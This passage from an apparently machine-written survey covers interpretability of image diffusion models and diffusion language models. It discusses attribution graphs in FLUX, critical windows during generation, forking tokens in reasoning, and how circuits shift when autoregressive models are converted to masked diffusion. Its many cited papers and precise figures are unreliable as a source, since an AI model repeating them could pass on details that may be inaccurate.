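If this is right, the model should work almost as well without the heads that attend most to the prompt's words. Removing a quarter of all heads, starting with those, lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for. But the researchers removed the heads only in the late denoising steps, so this is weak evidence about the early steps. Models such as FLUX and SDXL have no chat template, so they can't work in exactly this way.

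The label "text" can be misleading in models such as Qwen-Image, because a text position in joint attention may hold information that came from the unfinished image. Researchers have to look at a position's features to find out what kind of information it holds.

### From editable directions to attribution graphs

The search for features in image models began with the U-Net. According to *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), researchers first found directions in its bottleneck, the narrow middle part, and moving the activations along these directions changes an attribute of the picture. Later studies trained sparse autoencoders on U-Nets and found features that people could interpret and use for steering, including some in the bottleneck that drive gender, age and racial bias. Others did the same for FLUX, a large diffusion transformer. These studies could show that a feature affects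 the picture, but not which earlier features had activated it.

Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders and attribution graphs for language models, and *DifFRACT*, from June 2026, applies them to image models. It mainly studies FLUX.1[schnell], an open-weight model that makes a picture in four denoising steps. The first 19 of the model's 57 blocks are double-stream blocks, which have separate text and image streams. Each stream has its own MLPs, and the two exchange information only in joint attention. At the resolution Mazur and colleagues used, the image stream has 1,024 positions and the text stream has 512.

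They trained a separate transcoder for each stream in the first 16 blocks, 32 in all, with 49,152 features each. An image model runs the same network at every noise level, and an MLP's typical inputs change between steps. Each transcoder therefore adjusts its input x to the denoising step t before it looks for features:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the transcoder learns the functions scale and shift during training. Leaving out this adjustment doubled the error in the text stream of block 6 but made almost no difference in the image stream.

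When Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders, the model's final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The pictures kept their composition, but fine details changed. As in the language-model work, they add the transcoders' errors back for each input and freeze the attention weights and the normalization.

The biggest difference from the earlier graphs is what they explain. In a language model, a graph ends at the logits for the next token. A picture has no comparable single output, so the researcher chooses a target feature, for example one for "cat eyes" in the image stream, at one position, layer and denoising step. The graph decomposes the target's input, the number that goes into its activation function. A source feature at position p contributes

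A = z(p) · (gate ⊙ f) · g(p)

Here z(p) is the source's activation and f is the direction the source adds to the MLP's output. FLUX multiplies that output by a gate, a vector that is constant within one graph. The gradient g(p) measures how a change in the residual stream at p alters the target's input. Because attention connects the streams, a feature at a text position can have an edge to one at an image position, or vice versa. The contributions of features, errors and the original inputs add up to the target's input minus a constant. The decomposition also works for an inactive target, so a graph can show what keeps a feature inactive.

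A typical graph for an image feature starts with more than 10,000 nodes, because the image has 1,024 positions and each feature has a separate node at every position where it is active. The program builds the graph by following the most influential sources first, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. It then sums all nodes for the same feature, leaving about 900, and prunes these to about 310. Contributions from different positions can cancel in this sum, so the reduced graph can hide a feature that helps the target in one part of the picture and inhibits it in another.

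### From text to image in four steps

Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 pairs of prompt and image feature at each of the four steps. Sources in the text stream accounted for an average of 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Edges between the streams fell from 14.9% to 2.0% of all edges. The shift was in the same direction for all 20 pairs.

This is partly expected, since the image stream contains only noise at the start. Intervention provides evidence that the shares alone can't. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while equally strong suppression during the last two steps removed it from none of 36.

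Two other models changed in the same direction, but by different amounts. The text stream's share fell from 77.9% to 6.1% in FLUX.1[dev] and from 91.5% to 36.1% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Everything in the text stream counts as text in these figures, including whatever joint attention has copied there from the image.

### A bat without baseball

To test a graph, Mazur and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by a factor and see how the finished picture changes. A factor of −15 makes the feature contribute fifteen times its normal amount with the opposite sign. Interventions this strong can show what kind of effect a feature has, but not how much it contributes in an ordinary run. In ten experiments, people who didn't know which intervention had been used compared pictures made with and without it.

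For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the graph contained five concept features, which are active on the words "baseball bat", and five context features, which are active on related words such as "batter", "glove" and "hand". A search for features active on the words "baseball bat" would find only the concept features.

Suppressing the context features left an object shaped like a bat but with nothing to identify it as one, typically a plain wooden stick, in 87.5% of pictures. It replaced or removed the object in only 6.3%. Suppressing the concept features replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of pictures, for example by turning the bat into a ball, and left an unidentifiable bat-shaped object in 27.1%. With both groups suppressed, 2.1% of pictures still showed a recognizable bat.

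The 87.5% figure depends heavily on who labels the pictures. A vision-language model gave 37.5% for the same pictures, because it labeled many of the sticks as clear bats. Its figure was still higher for the context features than for the concept features, so the evidence that the two groups differ is stronger than the evidence for how much they differ.

The context features can also change which meaning of a word the model draws. Given just "a bat", FLUX drew the animal, although the graph also contained features for baseball. Amplifying the five context features 30-fold produced a baseball picture in 33% of cases, and amplifying them 100-fold produced one in 70%.

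### Turning a dog into a cat

Some edges in a graph are negative. In the graph for an image feature for cats, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They suspected that it keeps cat features inactive when the prompt asks for a dog. They tested this on 36 pictures from dog prompts for each intervention:

| Intervention on dog prompts | Factor | Pictures in which a cat appears |
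|---|---|---|
| invert the suppressor feature | −60 | 0% |
| suppress the dog features | −60 | 2.8% |
| do both | −30 and −20 | 36.1% |

Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of the 36 pictures, but a cat appeared in only one. Inverting the suppressor alone changed nothing, because the dog features were still active. Doing both produced cats far more often even though both factors were weaker, so the strength of the intervention can't easily explain the cats. The experiment isn't fully controlled, though, because, as Mazur and colleagues point out, the joint condition differs from the one that suppressed only the dog features in strength as well as in the suppressor. Suppressing the dog features at −20 without changing the suppressor would have been a cleaner comparison.

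### White stop signs

Image models often ignore a color that doesn't fit the object. When asked for a white stop sign, a black ladybug or a blue pomegranate, FLUX usually draws them red. In the graph for an image feature active on red regions, features for the requested color had negative edges to the "red" feature, while features on the words for the object had positive edges, and the positive contributions were larger.

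Suppressing only the red feature corrected a minority of pictures. When Mazur and colleagues also suppressed three associated text features from the graph, 26 to 30 of 30 pictures per prompt had the requested color. The improvement could have come merely from suppressing four features instead of one, so they ran a stricter comparison with eight prompts and 30 pictures per prompt. They always suppressed the same red feature along with three others, and varied only how they chose those three.

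| How the three companions were chosen | Requested color | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| no companions, red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
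| from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph method's 82.1% is not significantly better than the 76.7% for features that are often active together, a method that needs no graph. The graph method's remaining advantage is that it destroyed fewer objects. That gap was 7.9 points when one person judged the pictures, but 2.5 points and not significant when the vision-language model judged them. Nearly all the objects the graph method destroyed came from a single prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where all 30 were lost, apparently because the model relies partly on red to draw a strawberry at all.

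On FLUX.1[schnell], then, a statistical rule that needs little computation does almost as well as the graph. The graph had a clearer lead on the two other models, producing the requested color in 81.9% of cases against the rule's 62.7% on FLUX.1[dev], and in 65.7% against 41.4% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Only the vision-language model judged the pictures from these two models.

### Left, right, five and without

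FLUX, which also uses T5, handles spatial relations similarly to Wang and colleagues' T5 model. Mazur and colleagues found text features for "left" and "right" but no clear spatial features in the image stream. For "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph for a red image feature contained the "left" features. These were active on the whole phrase "red house on the left", as one would expect if the encoder had already merged the position into the words for the object. When the house and the car swapped descriptions, the "right" features replaced the "left" features in the graph.

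Amplifying "right" and suppressing "left" by a factor of ten moved the red object to the right half in 85% of pictures. Suppressing "left" alone just as strongly did so in 39%. A factor of 3 changed almost nothing, and a factor of 30 ruined most pictures.

Features for numbers work less well. When prompts asked for five objects, FLUX drew 5.31 on average. Amplifying the features for "three" changed the average to 4.33, "four" to 5.49, "five" to 6.44 and "seven" to 8.05. The average rose with the number amplified, but amplifying "five" moved it further from five. For the prompt "five apples", features for all the numbers from two to eight were active in the graph, so the model may represent only roughly how many objects to draw.

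FLUX mostly failed to follow negation, leaving out the cat in only 8.75% of pictures when given prompts like "a room without a cat". Mazur and colleagues found text features for emptiness that were active on "without", but amplifying them raised the figure to just 12.5%. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat every time. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but the information fails to reach the image. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the emptiness features respond to the word "without" and never represent that this room has no cat.

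### What the graphs leave out

The pruned graphs are least complete for image features. Each graph is supposed to explain a target's input minus the constant part of that input. Features account for 84% of this quantity for targets in the text stream, but only 46% for targets in the image stream. For the image-stream targets, error nodes account for another 30% and the original inputs for 12%, while thresholds and pruning remove the rest.

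The graphs also model only the first 16 blocks. They leave out three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks that follow, where text and image share the same weights. The effect of an intervention passes through all of these blocks before it reaches the picture. An intervention can therefore confirm that a feature matters for the result, but the steps from that feature to the pixels remain unknown.

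The published cases are not a random sample either. Mazur and colleagues looked through about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and pursued those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They say they chose the cases before they knew whether the interventions would work, and they published failures such as negation.

Frozen attention is a more serious limitation here than it was for the Dallas prompt. The small models used a query-key product to turn "above" into a position, and a graph with frozen attention can't include that step.

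## At which point in generation is each property of the output decided?

Suppressing the "cat" features in FLUX early in generation removed the cat from the image, but suppressing them late did not, so the cat became fixed somewhere in between. A critical window is a short stretch of generation in which a property of the output becomes fixed.

The most direct test is to stop generation partway and finish it several times with different random numbers. If half the finished pictures show a cat and half show a dog, the animal had not yet been decided at the stopping point. This doesn't work with a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, which adds no noise during generation, so researchers instead alter the prompt or an activation partway through and check whether the output changes.

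### Two clusters

Suppose the data are single numbers in two equally large clusters, centered at −μ and +μ, each with a variance of 1. Noise with standard deviation σ leaves the centers in place and widens each cluster to a variance of 1 + σ². The odds that a noisy value x came from the right-hand cluster are the ratio of the two Gaussian densities at x:

exp(−(x − μ)² / 2(1 + σ²)) / exp(−(x + μ)² / 2(1 + σ²)) = exp(2μx / (1 + σ²))

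Converting the odds to a probability gives the logistic function:

P(right | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μx / (1 + σ²)))

These are the probabilities for μ = 4 and a noisy value at the center of the right-hand cluster, x = 4:

| Noise σ | Probability of the right-hand cluster |
|---|---|
| 40 | 50.5% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 2 | 99.8% |
| 1 | over 99.9999% |

At σ = 40, noisy values are typically about 40 away from zero, but even x = 40 makes one cluster only 55% likely, so the choice is still open. Most of the change happens as σ falls from 8 to 2. With μ = 40, nearly the same change happens as σ falls from 80 to 20, so the cluster is decided earlier when the clusters are further apart.

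### Speciation and collapse

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, extended this calculation to images with methods from statistical physics. In their process, noising for a time t shrinks the image by a factor of e⁻ᵗ and adds noise whose variance approaches 1. Generation runs from large t down to 0. They assume two classes that differ along the direction in which the training data vary most. If Λ is the variance in that direction, Λe⁻²ᵗ of it remains at time t, and the noise hides it until

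t_S = ½ · ln Λ

This transition is called speciation. For pandas and seashores, Λ is 3.05 at 16 by 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 by 32, which gives speciation times of 0.56 and 1.25. Generation runs from larger times to smaller ones, so the model should choose between pandas and seashores earlier at the higher resolution.

The formula was tested on U-Nets trained on five two-class image collections. Each unfinished image was copied at a time t, both copies were completed with independent noise, and a classifier was used to check whether they ended in the same class. The share of matching pairs rose from 50% to 100% around the predicted time in all five collections. This agreement is impressive because the prediction uses only the correlations in the training data, with no information about the network. The change is gradual on real images, though, and becomes a sharp threshold only in the limit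 of very many dimensions.

Later in generation, the ideal denoiser goes through a second transition, collapse, after which each picture heads for one particular training image. For n training examples in d dimensions, from clusters with variance s², it happens at

t_C = ½ · ln(1 + s² / (n^(2/d) − 1))

With s = 1 and 100,000 examples, collapse occurs at t = 0.05 in 10 dimensions, almost at the end of generation, but earlier, at t = 0.79, in 100 dimensions. For collapse to occur as late as t = 0.05 in 100 dimensions, the training set would need 10⁵⁰ examples. Collapse usually doesn't occur in trained networks, so Biroli and colleagues had to use small training sets to observe it, in one case only 200 images.

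*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same transitions in diffusion over discrete values. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that when a model generates two coupled kinds of data, their shared features and their differences undergo speciation at different times.

### One theorem for noise and deleted text

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, treat generation in both diffusion and autoregressive models as the reverse of a process that gradually destroys an output. This process adds noise for a diffusion model and deletes tokens from the end for a language model. Each damaged version can depend only on the previous, less damaged one.

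Suppose a model writes stories about cats, dogs and other subjects. Take a cat story, delete its last T tokens and let the model write a new ending. The theorem applies if T meets two conditions, stated in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The shortened cat stories must be within ε of shortened pet stories in general, and the shortened pet stories must be at least 1 − ε² from all the others. The rewritten stories are then distributed almost like pet stories in general, within a distance of

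ε · (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

where W is the probability of the other stories divided by that of pet stories. The text that remains settles that the story is about a pet, but leaves the animal open. The critical window for "cat" lies between this point and the point at which the remaining text also settles the animal.

With ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.085 when pet stories and other stories are equally common. If only one story in ten is about a pet, W is 9 and the bound is 0.37, which guarantees very little.

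Unlike earlier theories, the theorem makes no assumptions about the shape of the data. But it doesn't guarantee that any T meets both conditions, or that the window is short. Li and colleagues work these out for particular cases. For two Gaussian clusters, the window's width doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. They also model solving a math problem as a random walk, in which a strong solver steps toward the solution with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window is then on the order of 1/Δ² steps wide, roughly 100 if Δ is 0.1 but 10,000 if Δ is 0.01, so subtle differences can take many steps to settle. Because the theory concerns only the distribution of outputs, it can locate a decision but can't identify the features or heads that carry it out.

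### Layout, style and texture

Researchers often test real image generators by swapping the prompt partway through generation. In *Conditional Image Generation with Pretrained Generative Model* (2023), the image still matched the first prompt when a different one was used for the last 40% of the steps. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) removes the prompt after a chosen step and concludes that it mainly determines the overall shape early in generation, while the model fills in the details without it. *Switti* (2024) reports a similar pattern outside diffusion, in a transformer that generates images scale by scale, from coarse to fine. The prompt has minimal influence on the content at the last two scales.

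Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, measured how late in generation a prompt change can still add a concept to the image, using about 800 concept descriptions and five models. For example, they start with the prompt "a realistic photo of a person", switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at some step, and have a vision-language model check whether the person looks old. They repeat this for every step and many starting noises. Time of day, weather, season and color needed an early switch, while age and gender could wait until the middle. A horse in a living room needed an unusually early switch, so a concept's decision time can vary between pictures.

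Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the beginning, middle and end of generation. They labeled features with the objects that appear where the features are active. From the features at the first step, they predicted where each object in the prompt would end up. The predicted and actual regions overlapped by about 0.26 on average (shared area divided by combined area). That is a rough match, but at this step the model's estimate of the clean image shows nothing recognizable. By the middle of generation, the predictions had mostly stopped improving.

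A predictable layout can still be changed, however, much as a language model's answer can be predictable before its reasoning and still change. Tinaz and colleagues amplified the features for a bee, a book or a dog in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. Early in generation, this moved the object to the chosen quarter. In the middle it failed, and in one picture a teacup turned into a book while the original large book stayed where it was. Features for style behaved differently:

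| Stage of the intervention | Moving an object | Adding a style, such as a cartoon look |
|---|---|---|
| early | works | changes the layout but doesn't add the style |
| middle | fails | works and keeps the layout |
| final | fails | changes only minor textures |

The early interventions had to be strong, possibly because the U-Net's shortcut connections carry information around the place where the researchers intervened.

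The steps at which style appears to be decided depend partly on the kind of intervention. Sammani and colleagues found that a style had to enter the prompt early, which seems to conflict with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that style could be changed in the middle stage. But a prompt changed early still conditions the middle steps, whereas Tinaz and colleagues intervened in one stage at a time. Adding a feature at every image position, as they did, may also have a stronger effect than adding a word to the prompt.

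*Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (2026) perturbed the sampling of the image model JiT-B in eight successive windows and measured how coarse and fine components of the final image responded. Both responded most in the first window. By the second, the response of the coarsest component, the average over the whole image, had fallen by 79%, while that of the finest had fallen by only 31%. Fine detail therefore stays changeable for longer than overall composition, but late steps are still less effective than early ones for changing it.

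### Guidance in the middle

Another way to find out which steps matter is to apply classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect, at only some of them. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) turned guidance on only between two noise levels and searched for the best interval. They scored images from ImageNet models by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

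| Model | FID, guidance at every step | FID, guidance in the best interval |
|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.68 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.40 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 |

For EDM2-XXL, the best guidance interval covered 6 of the 32 steps, at noise levels between 0.19 and 1.61. Guidance at high noise pushed pictures toward a few standard compositions for each prompt. In a one-dimensional example with exact denoisers, it almost eliminated one of two clusters. Guidance at low noise made little difference.

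Critical windows may explain why guidance works best within a limited interval of noise levels. At high noise the composition is still undecided, so guidance reduces the variety of layouts, and at low noise little is left to decide. But Kynkäänniemi and colleagues leave open whether their interval overlaps with the speciation interval that Biroli and colleagues predict. The best interval also depends on how quality is measured. By a second measure, based on a different image network, the best interval for the same model was between noise levels of 0.60 and 5.00.

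### Tokens at which a text branches

The corresponding test for a language model cuts off a text at some token and has the model continue it many times. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) used this resampling to look for forking tokens, single tokens that greatly change the rest of the text when replaced. It examined GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found abrupt changes in many texts. Some forking tokens were unexpected, such as space characters.

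*Forking Fast* (2026) does this for written reasoning with fewer samples. The model first writes one chain of reasoning, always choosing the most probable token. At each position t, the method samples new continuations and counts their final answers to estimate the outcome distribution oₜ. If 90% of continuations led to the answer 12 before some token and only 20% after it, that token would be a fork. A change-point algorithm divides the chain into segments at such jumps, and the method pools counts from nearby positions within each segment. Pooling reduces the number of continuations needed at each position, which matters because sampling 100 at every token of a 500-token chain would require 50,000 generated texts. In these chains, oₜ stays flat or drifts slowly over long segments and then changes suddenly, sometimes after a single token.

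Li and colleagues first checked their theory on a task with known branching points. Llama 3.1 8B had to fill five blanks with one of two options each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". The chance of getting the original answers again jumped exactly where the text first identified an option. They then tested three models on seven reasoning benchmarks, with 400 questions from each. They cut each answer at several points, resampled it 100 times at each point, and counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. These are the results on the MATH benchmark:

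| Model | Answers with a critical window | How much less accurate those answers were |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2% | 41 points |
| Phi-3 7B | 30.2% | 36 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.6% | 46 points |

Across all benchmarks, the difference in accuracy ranged from 3 to 73 points. Li and colleagues say that critical windows lower accuracy, but hard questions could produce both more mistakes and more sudden changes. Comparing answers to the same question with and without a window would help separate the two explanations.

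Resampling also can't distinguish a plan from a context that leaves few options. If nearly every continuation of a couplet ends in the same word, the model may have chosen that word at the line break, or that word may be the only common one that rhymes and makes sense.

### What can still be changed

In an autoregressive model, a mistake stays in the context for the rest of the text, though the model can still write a correction. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on corrections can therefore help a model recover from a harmful or mistaken beginning, by making a good continuation more likely.

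The experiments on Stable Diffusion and the letter-adding model showed that later denoising steps rarely change a property set early, although each step can change every pixel.

The ability to revise tokens may also matter less for speed than many researchers argue. A masked diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens over several steps and by default keeps each one, while uniform diffusion starts from random tokens and can replace any of them repeatedly. The usual argument is that masked models need more steps because they can't correct tokens they chose together. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, prove that for certain artificial datasets of sequences of length d, masked models can need about d runs of the network, while uniform and Gaussian diffusion need about √d (leaving out logarithmic factors). The difference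 comes from the width of the critical window, which takes up about 1/d of the noise range in masked diffusion and about 1/√d in the other two, or 0.01% against 1% for d = 10,000. Running the network gives useful information only inside the window, and a narrower window is harder to find. The lower bound for masked models assumes a denoiser whose errors hide as much information as possible, so it may not apply to a trained one.

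## Does the mechanism change when text is generated by diffusion or images token by token?

Any difference found so far between language models and image models could come from the medium or from the generation procedure. Models that cross the usual pairing help to separate the two explanations:

| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Claude Haiku, Qwen, Llama | Dream, LLaDA, DiffuLLaMA |
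| Images | Janus-Pro, LlamaGen | Stable Diffusion, FLUX |

The generation procedure is probably responsible if a mechanism changes when text models switch to diffusion, but probably not if diffusion and token-by-token image models show the same pattern.

### How a masked diffusion language model fills in text

A masked diffusion language model learns by restoring hidden words. For each training text, the program picks a random share t between 0 and 1 and replaces that share of the tokens with a mask token. The network then predicts the hidden tokens. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, give the loss as the average over many texts of

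L = (1/t) · Σ −log p(xᵢ | xₜ)

where xₜ is the partly masked text and the sum runs over the masked positions i. The factor 1/t makes up for the smaller number of terms when few tokens are hidden.

To generate an answer, the model starts with a row of masks after the prompt. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position. The sampler keeps some of these predictions and masks the rest again for the next step. It can choose the ones to keep at random or keep those to which the network assigns the highest probability.

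A masked diffusion model attends in both directions, so it can fill a blank using the words on either side of it. In "a red cube to the left of a ▢ sphere", it can use "sphere" to choose the color, whereas a left-to-right model chooses the color before it writes "sphere". But when the sampler fills several blanks in one step, it draws each token independently. If "Sherlock Holmes" and "Father Brown" are equally likely, filling both blanks at once gives "Sherlock Brown" or "Father Holmes" half the time.

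### Copying from both directions

The cleanest comparison of the two procedures uses very small models. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) tested whether masked diffusion models learn induction heads, the mechanism that continues repeated text. They trained autoregressive and masked diffusion transformers with one to three layers and no MLPs. Both kinds had the same architecture, data and training recipe, so only the objective and the direction of attention differed.

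An autoregressive induction head matches the current token with an earlier copy of it. A masked position has no token to match, so the diffusion model uses the tokens on either side. In the first layer, one head copies the identity of the left neighbor to each position, and another does the same for the right neighbor. Induction heads in the second layer attend from the mask to a position with the same neighbors and copy that position's token to the mask. The circuit works about equally well whether the matching position comes earlier or later in the text.

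Catruna and Radoi tested the two routes by making them favor different answers. The model had to fill a gap between X and Y, where one passage in the context had A after X and another had B before Y. It gave A and B nearly equal probability. Ablating the head for left neighbors shifted the prediction toward B, and ablating the head for right neighbors shifted it toward A.

They also measured how much repetition raised the log probability of the correct token, using random tokens so that knowledge of English couldn't help. In the two-layer autoregressive model the gain was 3.46 nats, which multiplies the probability by about 32. The diffusion model gained 2.23 nats when it had only the neighbors on the left and 4.39 when it had those on both sides. Its advantage therefore comes from the extra context, not from a better way of copying.

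Catruna and Radoi found that the text diffusion models they studied compute the share of masked tokens, a computation with no obvious counterpart in a left-to-right model. Unlike image denoisers, these models did not receive the noise level as an input. A probe could read the share from a single position after the first attention layer, and changing the activations along the probe's direction changed how spread out the predictions were.

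### Converting an autoregressive model

Training a large masked model from scratch is expensive, so developers sometimes convert an autoregressive model by training it further on masted text. Dream was converted this way from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA from LLaMA-2-7B. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares the two models in each pair on four tasks.

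In two of the four tasks, the text before the answer is enough to work it out. These are indirect object identification, which the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small performs, and naming a year later than a given one. The other two depend more on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 6 and 8 to make 24. A left-to-right model must write the "6 ×" of "6 × (8 − 4)" before it has written the part that makes it correct. The last task is to fill in a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

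For each model pair and task, the researchers selected 500 examples that both models had solved. They then used gradients to estimate how much each edge, a connection from one head or MLP to a later one, contributed to the difference in output between the original prompt and one altered to change the answer. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model. These are the connections estimated to be most influential, and they may not form a complete circuit.

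The first measure is the overlap between the two sets, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either set. An overlap of 0.193 means that 324 of each model's 1,000 edges also appear in the other's. The second measure is the average layer, weighted by attribution:

center = Σ (l · Aₗ) / Σ Aₗ

Here Aₗ is the total attribution of the components in layer l. If layer 2 had an attribution of 1, layer 10 had 3, and all other layers had 0, the center would be layer 8.

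| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Center before conversion | Center after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
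| Missing phrase | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Missing phrase | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the old pathways when the preceding text is enough, but reorganizes the computation and moves it to earlier layers when the model has to use the whole sequence.

The overlaps don't fit that division, because Qwen and Dream share more edges on the missing phrase, where the computation was supposedly reorganized, than on the indirect object, where it was supposedly preserved. LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA share only 162 of 1,000 edges on the indirect object. This is far more than two random selections would share, but "preserved" overstates the similarity. The number also depends on how the researchers altered the prompts. When they swapped the two names in the sentence instead, the overlap on the indirect object was 0.390.

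An ablation is better evidence of some reuse. Removing the shared edges reduced accuracy on the indirect object to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at about 92%.

The depth measure fits the conclusion better, but the later-year task also moves earlier, by 4.3 layers in one pair and 5.6 in the other. The result for the missing phrase is also uncertain. Kong and colleagues' main result, with three denoising steps, is a center of 3.8, but their separate check on Qwen and Dream gave about 10.6 with both two and four steps. They don't explain the difference. If 10.6 is more accurate, this task moved by about three layers, less than the later-year task did, and Countdown is the only task with a large shift.

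On Countdown, the shift was large in both pairs, even when the researchers kept as few as 50 edges. Setting the diffusion model's most important early components to zero cut its accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while removing random or later components left it at 89.4%. The same ablation in the autoregressive partner would have been a useful comparison, because damage to early layers may harm any model. The 500 examples are also unusual, since both models solved only about 20% of the Countdown problems.

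Kong and colleagues report that the converted models spread computation over more components. They passed each important component's output through the unembedding and measured the gap between the top two logits. On the later-year task, the average gap was 3.1 in Qwen and 0.09 in Dream. But it was only 0.11 in LLaMA, which is also autoregressive, and 0.04 in DiffuLLaMA. Sharply specialized components therefore seem to be a property of Qwen more than of autoregressive models in general.

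Even the Countdown shift can't yet be attributed to diffusion. Kong and colleagues point out that the conversion changed the objective, the training data and the way the model receives its input together. Training Qwen further on Dream's data with the old objective would separate some of these causes.

### Features of a word that isn't there yet

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published the first set of sparse autoencoders for diffusion language models. They trained the autoencoders on six layers each of Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, a masked model trained from scratch, and on Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B for comparison. Activations at hidden and visible positions in a masked text may differ, so they trained one version of each autoencoder on the hidden positions and another on the visible ones.

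Replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction normally makes its predictions worse. In the early layers of both diffusion models, this sometimes improved predictions, for unknown reasons. The effect was absent or much weaker in the autoregressive models.

The features also let researchers track a position before it has a token. Wang and colleagues gave Dream 800 school math problems and had it fill in one token per step for 128 steps. It solved 8% of the problems when it filled positions in random order, and 56% or 59% when it filled the positions it was most certain about first, depending on how they measured certainty. With the two better orders, the active features at still-masked positions changed a lot at first and then settled. In the deep layers, the active features at a position kept changing after the sampler had fixed its token. This can't happen in an ordinary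 autoregressive model, because later tokens don't affect the activations at earlier positions.

The change was limited, since the strongest feature at a position mostly stayed the same from step to step. Wang and colleagues suggest that the movement of features could indicate a good filling order. Three orders are too few to show that, and the difference in accuracy may have other causes. For example, a random order can fill in the final answer before the calculation.

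They also compared steering in the two kinds of model, by adding a feature's direction to the activations and measuring how much more the text expressed the concept. The overall score adds 0.3 times the relative improvement in perplexity, a measure of fluency. These are the results for Qwen and for the Dream autoencoders trained on masked positions:

| Layer | Concept gain, Qwen | Concept gain, Dream | Overall score, Qwen | Overall score, Dream |
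|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering often works better in diffusion models. But up to layer 14, adding the feature brought out the concept at least as strongly in Qwen, an autoregressive model, as in Dream, a diffusion model. Where Dream scored higher in those layers, it did so because its text stayed more fluent. Dream clearly led in concept gain only in the last two layers. The researchers also added the feature to Dream at every position in each of 30 denoising steps, whereas Qwen processes each position once. Dream's higher scores may therefore reflect more opportunities to intervene rather than better features.

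### Images one token at a time

There is little evidence on autoregressive image generators. Most of it comes from a few 2026 preprints, none of which traces a circuit from the prompt to the image.

The most detailed study, by Huang (2026) in *LOCUS*, examines Janus-Pro-7B, which generates an image as 576 tokens, in 24 rows of 24 from top to bottom. Huang ran the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car", copied the activations from one run into the other over part of the sequence, and checked whether the image changed accordingly.

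The number of objects changed in half the cases once the copied part covered the first 48 tokens, and their position once it covered the first 84, or two to four rows. Color, size and material needed 163 to 232 copied tokens, or seven to ten rows, to change as often. The attributes changed in the same order in two other token-by-token generators, LlamaGen-XL and Lumina-mGPT 2.0.

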